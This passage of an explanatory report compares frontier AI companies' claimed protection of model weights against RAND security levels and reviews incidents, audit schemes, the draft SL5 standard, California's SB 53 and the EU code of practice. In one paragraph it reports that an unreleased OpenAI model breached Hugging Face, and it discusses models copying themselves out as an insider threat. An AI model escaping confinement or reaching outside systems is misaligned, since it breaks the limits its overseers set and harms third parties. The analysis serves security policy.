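| OpenAI | Its High controls, with no outside attacker named | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | A guess: slightly above SL2 |
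| Anthropic | ASL-3 | Highly protected against most attackers, including crime groups and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the insider exemption makes it doubtful |
| xAI | No stronger tier for future models | Can stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible |

Google gave no evidence for its claim, and Stein-Perlman doesn't explain why he believes it. The claim is the most credible of the four but also the least ambitious, because SL2 is probably a modest standard for a company with Google's experience.

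His estimate for OpenAI is based on the least evidence, because OpenAI wrote nothing of substance about its security and didn't explicitly say that it was meeting its own High standard.

He doubts xAI because few technology companies are secure enough to stop a motivated non-state actor, and even Google doesn't claim to be. He adds that xAI hasn't demonstrated anything about its security, and that there is little reason to expect it to do better than its competitors. The comparison with Google is weaker than it looks, because Google's policy recommended only SL2 for these models, so it had no reason to claim more. The lack of evidence is a better reason for doubt, because xAI's claim was about as strong as Anthropic's, but Anthropic published a report on its controls and xAI offered no justification.

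In *Security*, a May 2025 talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. She didn't say which companies she meant.

Thiergart described this as her own estimate, which nobody had stated publicly. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants companies to be able to reach SL5, so she probably knew things that Stein-Perlman, who relied on published documents, could not. But outsiders can't check what she knew. Her group exists to strengthen security, which gives her a reason to stress how weak it is, but she also has a reason not to embarrass the companies she works with.

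The two estimates roughly agree that the leading companies were around SL2 or SL3 in mid-2025, but they may not measure quite the same thing. "Finishing" a level makes sense for a benchmark, because a company can be halfway through RAND's list of SL3 measures. Stein-Perlman seems to ask which attackers a company could stop, and a company with half the SL3 measures might stop none of the additional attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

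Thiergart said in her talk that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centres. Weights kept this way could be stolen from a laptop even if the company's data centre was very secure.

Both estimates are more than a year old. Google has since raised its recommendation to level 2+, and OpenAI has rated a model Critical, but these changes don't show what security either company has in place. The newer evidence mostly concerns the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, is meant to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also describes gaps in current hardware. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, the feature that keeps a model's memory private depends on the separate main processor, and chip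 makers' own threat models leave out physical attacks. This is good evidence that no company is at SL5, but it doesn't help to tell an SL2 company from an SL3 one.

### What incidents can show

A theft would test a claimed level more directly, but only if the claim covered both that kind of attacker and the material stolen. The best-known incidents don't meet these conditions, for different reasons.

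On the day xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated non-state actor, a news report revealed that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok. This suggests that xAI was careless with at least one product. But it is weak evidence about whether a determined hacker could reach the model weights, because nobody had to break in to get the conversations and xAI presumably keeps the weights on different systems.

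Thiergart cites an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, a case that became public in 2024. The engineer was an insider, and RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, so the case doesn't contradict Google's claim to have reached SL2. It is some evidence that Google was not at SL3, which does include insiders. But documents are much easier to take than model weights, because 500 documents fit on a memory stick and a large model can fill a terabyte or more. A company may also guard the two very differently.

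In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached Hugging Face. The breach shows that OpenAI failed at least once to confine a model to the systems it was supposed to use. This matters for weight security because a thief inside the network still has to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, and the EU's code of practice also lists self-exfiltration under insider threats. However, the breach doesn't show that OpenAI's weights were poorly protected, because the model attacked another company and OpenAI may run models that use outside tools on less isolated systems than the ones that store its weights.

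OpenAI's High tier is so vague about attackers that it's hard to say whether the breach contradicts it. Even if a gang stole OpenAI's weights, nobody could show from the policy that OpenAI had promised to stop that gang. xAI's claim is less believable, but a theft by criminals would be direct evidence against it.

A single theft would not prove that a company falls short of its stated level, since RAND's levels only require that attacks will "likely" fail. A year without a reported theft would not prove that the company meets that level either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two crime groups each make one serious attempt on a company every year. Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success if the company is at SL3 and a 50 percent chance if it is weaker.

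- The chance of a year with no theft is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent at SL3 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent for the weaker company. An observer who started out undecided would become about 72 percent confident that the company is at SL3.
- If only half of all thefts ever become public, the chance of a year with no reported theft is 81 percent at SL3 and 56 percent for the weaker company. The same observer would be only 59 percent confident in SL3.
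- If the public did learn of a theft during the year, there would still be a 30 percent chance that the company was at SL3 and had been unlucky.

Silence is even weaker evidence about states, because a spy agency has good reasons to hide a theft.

### Who could check a claim

Some developers' policies, including OpenAI's and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, already provide for outside audits. But a company that hires its own auditors usually decides how much of their findings to publish, and Anthropic kept its auditors' findings on ASL-3 private.

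Auditors can check whether a company has a list of measures in place, but properly testing whether it would stop a given attacker takes a team with that attacker's resources. RAND's OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate, has about ten professionals for several months. Ten people working for four months put in about 170 person-weeks, while three testers working for two weeks put in six. The testers might find serious flaws, but their failure to break in would be weak evidence that the company could stop a crime syndicate. A test for SL4 would need up to 100 people for a year, with the powers of an intelligence agency, which no private firm can offer.

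In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered who else could do the checking. They studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They found that the schemes needed competent leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Schemes that were weak in any of these areas had more frequent gaps in security.

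They then sketched four options for AI. The table gives their ratings.

| Option | Who checks, and how | Level of security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | A new institute in the US Commerce Department, through inspections, audits and government penetration tests | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Third-party assessors, through regular scans and periodic audits | Medium | Medium |
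| Certification by an industry body | Third-party auditors, whose work a committee reviews | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody has to, though companies could get access to government penetration tests and staff vetting | Low | Light |

Government enforcement is the only option that would require protection against state attackers. It is also the only one under which the government would routinely test companies itself, which may be the only way to check a claim of SL4 or above. However, it would place the heaviest burden on developers and could harm innovation and American competitiveness.

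The authorisation scheme would probably not give readers a RAND level. Its High, Medium and Low tiers would depend on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a failure, so a company with a High authorisation might still not have said what kind of attacker it defends against. Companies would have weak incentives to join the industry scheme, and Mitch and colleagues expect its requirements to be lenient. But it would publish a register of certified companies, so outsiders could at least look up whether anyone had checked a claim.

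The United States currently has something closest to self-regulation. Developers have written their own requirements and a few have some outside verification, but they can mostly change the requirements when they don't meet them. Mitch and colleagues think the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to become, and that strict government-led standards may be justified if decision-makers think catastrophes are possible.

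### Turning SL5 into controls

Assessors need a more specific standard than "would probably stop a crime syndicate". Thiergart and colleagues have begun to write one for SL5. Their standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It lists what an organisation must add or change, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what is new for SL5.

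The main idea is to keep weights in small, isolated areas called weight enclaves, inside a larger network that has no outside connections:

- Each enclave must fit in a single building and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed.
- Physical limits on outgoing data should prevent theft even if everything else fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.
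- Buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold classified information, with double-door entrances and shielding against stray radio signals.
- Staff fall into five sensitivity levels with increasingly thorough vetting and monitoring. Entering the most sensitive areas without an escort takes the highest level, and two people must be present.

These requirements are much easier to check than a goal, because an inspector can see, for example, whether an enclave spans two buildings. They are also very inconvenient for developers who want to train one model across several sites. That involves moving a lot of data between sites, which the paper says may be infeasible under its limits. It speculates that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media.

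Meeting every requirement in the draft would not show that a company is at SL5. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and states that many other controls are necessary. It also leaves three large questions open: whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether long-distance links between enclaves can withstand attacks by states.

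The standard also has a wider scope than RAND's scale, covering research code, models' inputs and outputs, and sabotage as well as the theft of weights. A company that claimed SL5 would therefore have to say whether it meant RAND's level or the standard.

The draft's verification rules are weaker than the ones it borrows from. The draft has a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit a facility. Unless that changes, a facility's SL5 status would start as the company's own claim.

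The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This makes sense if SL5 is too slow for everyday work, but it means a stated level could also describe security that a company is ready for and has not yet adopted. A company running at SL3 could truthfully call itself ready for SL5, and once it decided to switch, a state would still have up to six months to steal the weights.

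*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, is more pessimistic about what companies can do alone. It argues that SL5 requires measures only a government can provide, including air-gapped facilities at secure locations and help from counterintelligence agencies. Like Nevo, it argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for such security, and adds that each extra layer costs much more. Thiergart and colleagues agree that companies may need the government, especially for vetting staff, but think they can build a lot of it themselves. The disagreement is probably smallest on buildings, since companies can build isolated facilities if they are willing to pay. Government help with counterintelligence is harder to replace, because a company can't tap a foreign spy agency's communications to find out whom it has recruited.

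Thiergart described the difficulty with staff in her 2025 talk. Many of the companies' technical employees aren't US citizens, and she thinks government clearances take too long for the industry. Dividing information into small compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. The five sensitivity levels are an attempt at a substitute for these measures, and nobody yet knows if they would stop a well-prepared state agent.

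### What California requires

Neither California nor the EU requires a company to reach a RAND level. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), is mostly about disclosure. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, large frontier developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing risks, so a company that publishes one set of practices and follows another would be breaking the law.

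The law's clause on unreleased weights covers tampering as well as theft. It doesn't require companies to name attackers, so even OpenAI's phrase "external and internal adversaries" would satisfy it.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company's framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether its safeguards work. Describing outside assessments is a lighter duty than having outsiders test the security of the weights. Companies must update their frameworks at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so readers should at least be able to follow changes in the wording.

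Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that companies may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A company could try to use this to hide which attackers it expects to stop, as well as details that would help a thief.

### Does the EU's code set a minimum of SL3?

The EU's code of practice goes further and calls for a security goal as well as measures, but signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and other companies have to show compliance another way. Seven of the twelve companies that METR compares have signed the part on safety and security: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Magic and Naver are not on the Commission's list of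 signatories.

The earlier third draft did set a minimum. *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, describes it as calling for measures that at least meet RAND's SL3 target. METR based an early version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* on that draft, which is probably why the sample has an SL3 minimum. For models that could automate much of AI research, the sample calls for SL4 or higher, but notes that nobody had yet developed the necessary measures.

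The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets no such minimum in its security commitment. The Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter* cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their measures with. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects. In doing so, it must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

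The code therefore kept the kinds of attacker in SL3 but left out how capable they are. A company that aimed to stop only amateur hackers and careless employees would still have named a non-state threat and an insider threat. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, could object that this goal is too weak for a dangerous model, since signatories also promise to keep the risk from theft acceptable. But the code doesn't specify the attackers' budget, team size or chance of success, which the AI Office could use to show that the goal is too weak.

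The code also has a list of measures, a little like a RAND benchmark. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit how fast data can leave through interfaces that reach them, and check the backgrounds of people with access. These overlap a good deal with RAND's SL3 list. The code also includes confidential computing, a main SL4 measure, but only "as appropriate". It doesn't list approval by a second person or two independent layers of defence, both of which RAND expects at SL3. Companies may replace any of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective.

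The code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. It lets companies introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so the weights may have weaker protection early in training.

METR kept RAND's levels in the later versions of its sample text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) compares the August and November 2025 versions and notes that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers. In August, METR asked for SL3 before a company develops a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. In November, it asked for "independent assurance" of SL3 before development begins, so the company would have to prove its level to someone else before there are any weights to steal. METR also added SL4 for models that could run multi-day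 cyberattacks on their own. It warns that its sample measures may not be enough, and companies are free to ignore them.

The EU's regulators can learn much more than the public. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report that states its security goal, lists all its security measures and explains how they meet the goal. It can't redact the report unless a national security law requires it. It must also attach any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, it must update its own report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

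The report is still the company's own account. The code calls for outside security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the company seems to be the first judge of that. The report is also due only when a model goes on sale. A developer could use a very capable model internally for months before then, which Thiergart and colleagues consider the main reason for SL5. The duty to protect the weights applies during those months, but the AI Office wouldn't yet have the report on how the company was doing it.

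The AI Office also needs staff to check the reports. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the code supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that its existing experts were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They recommended paying much more than is usual in government, because the office has to hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees.
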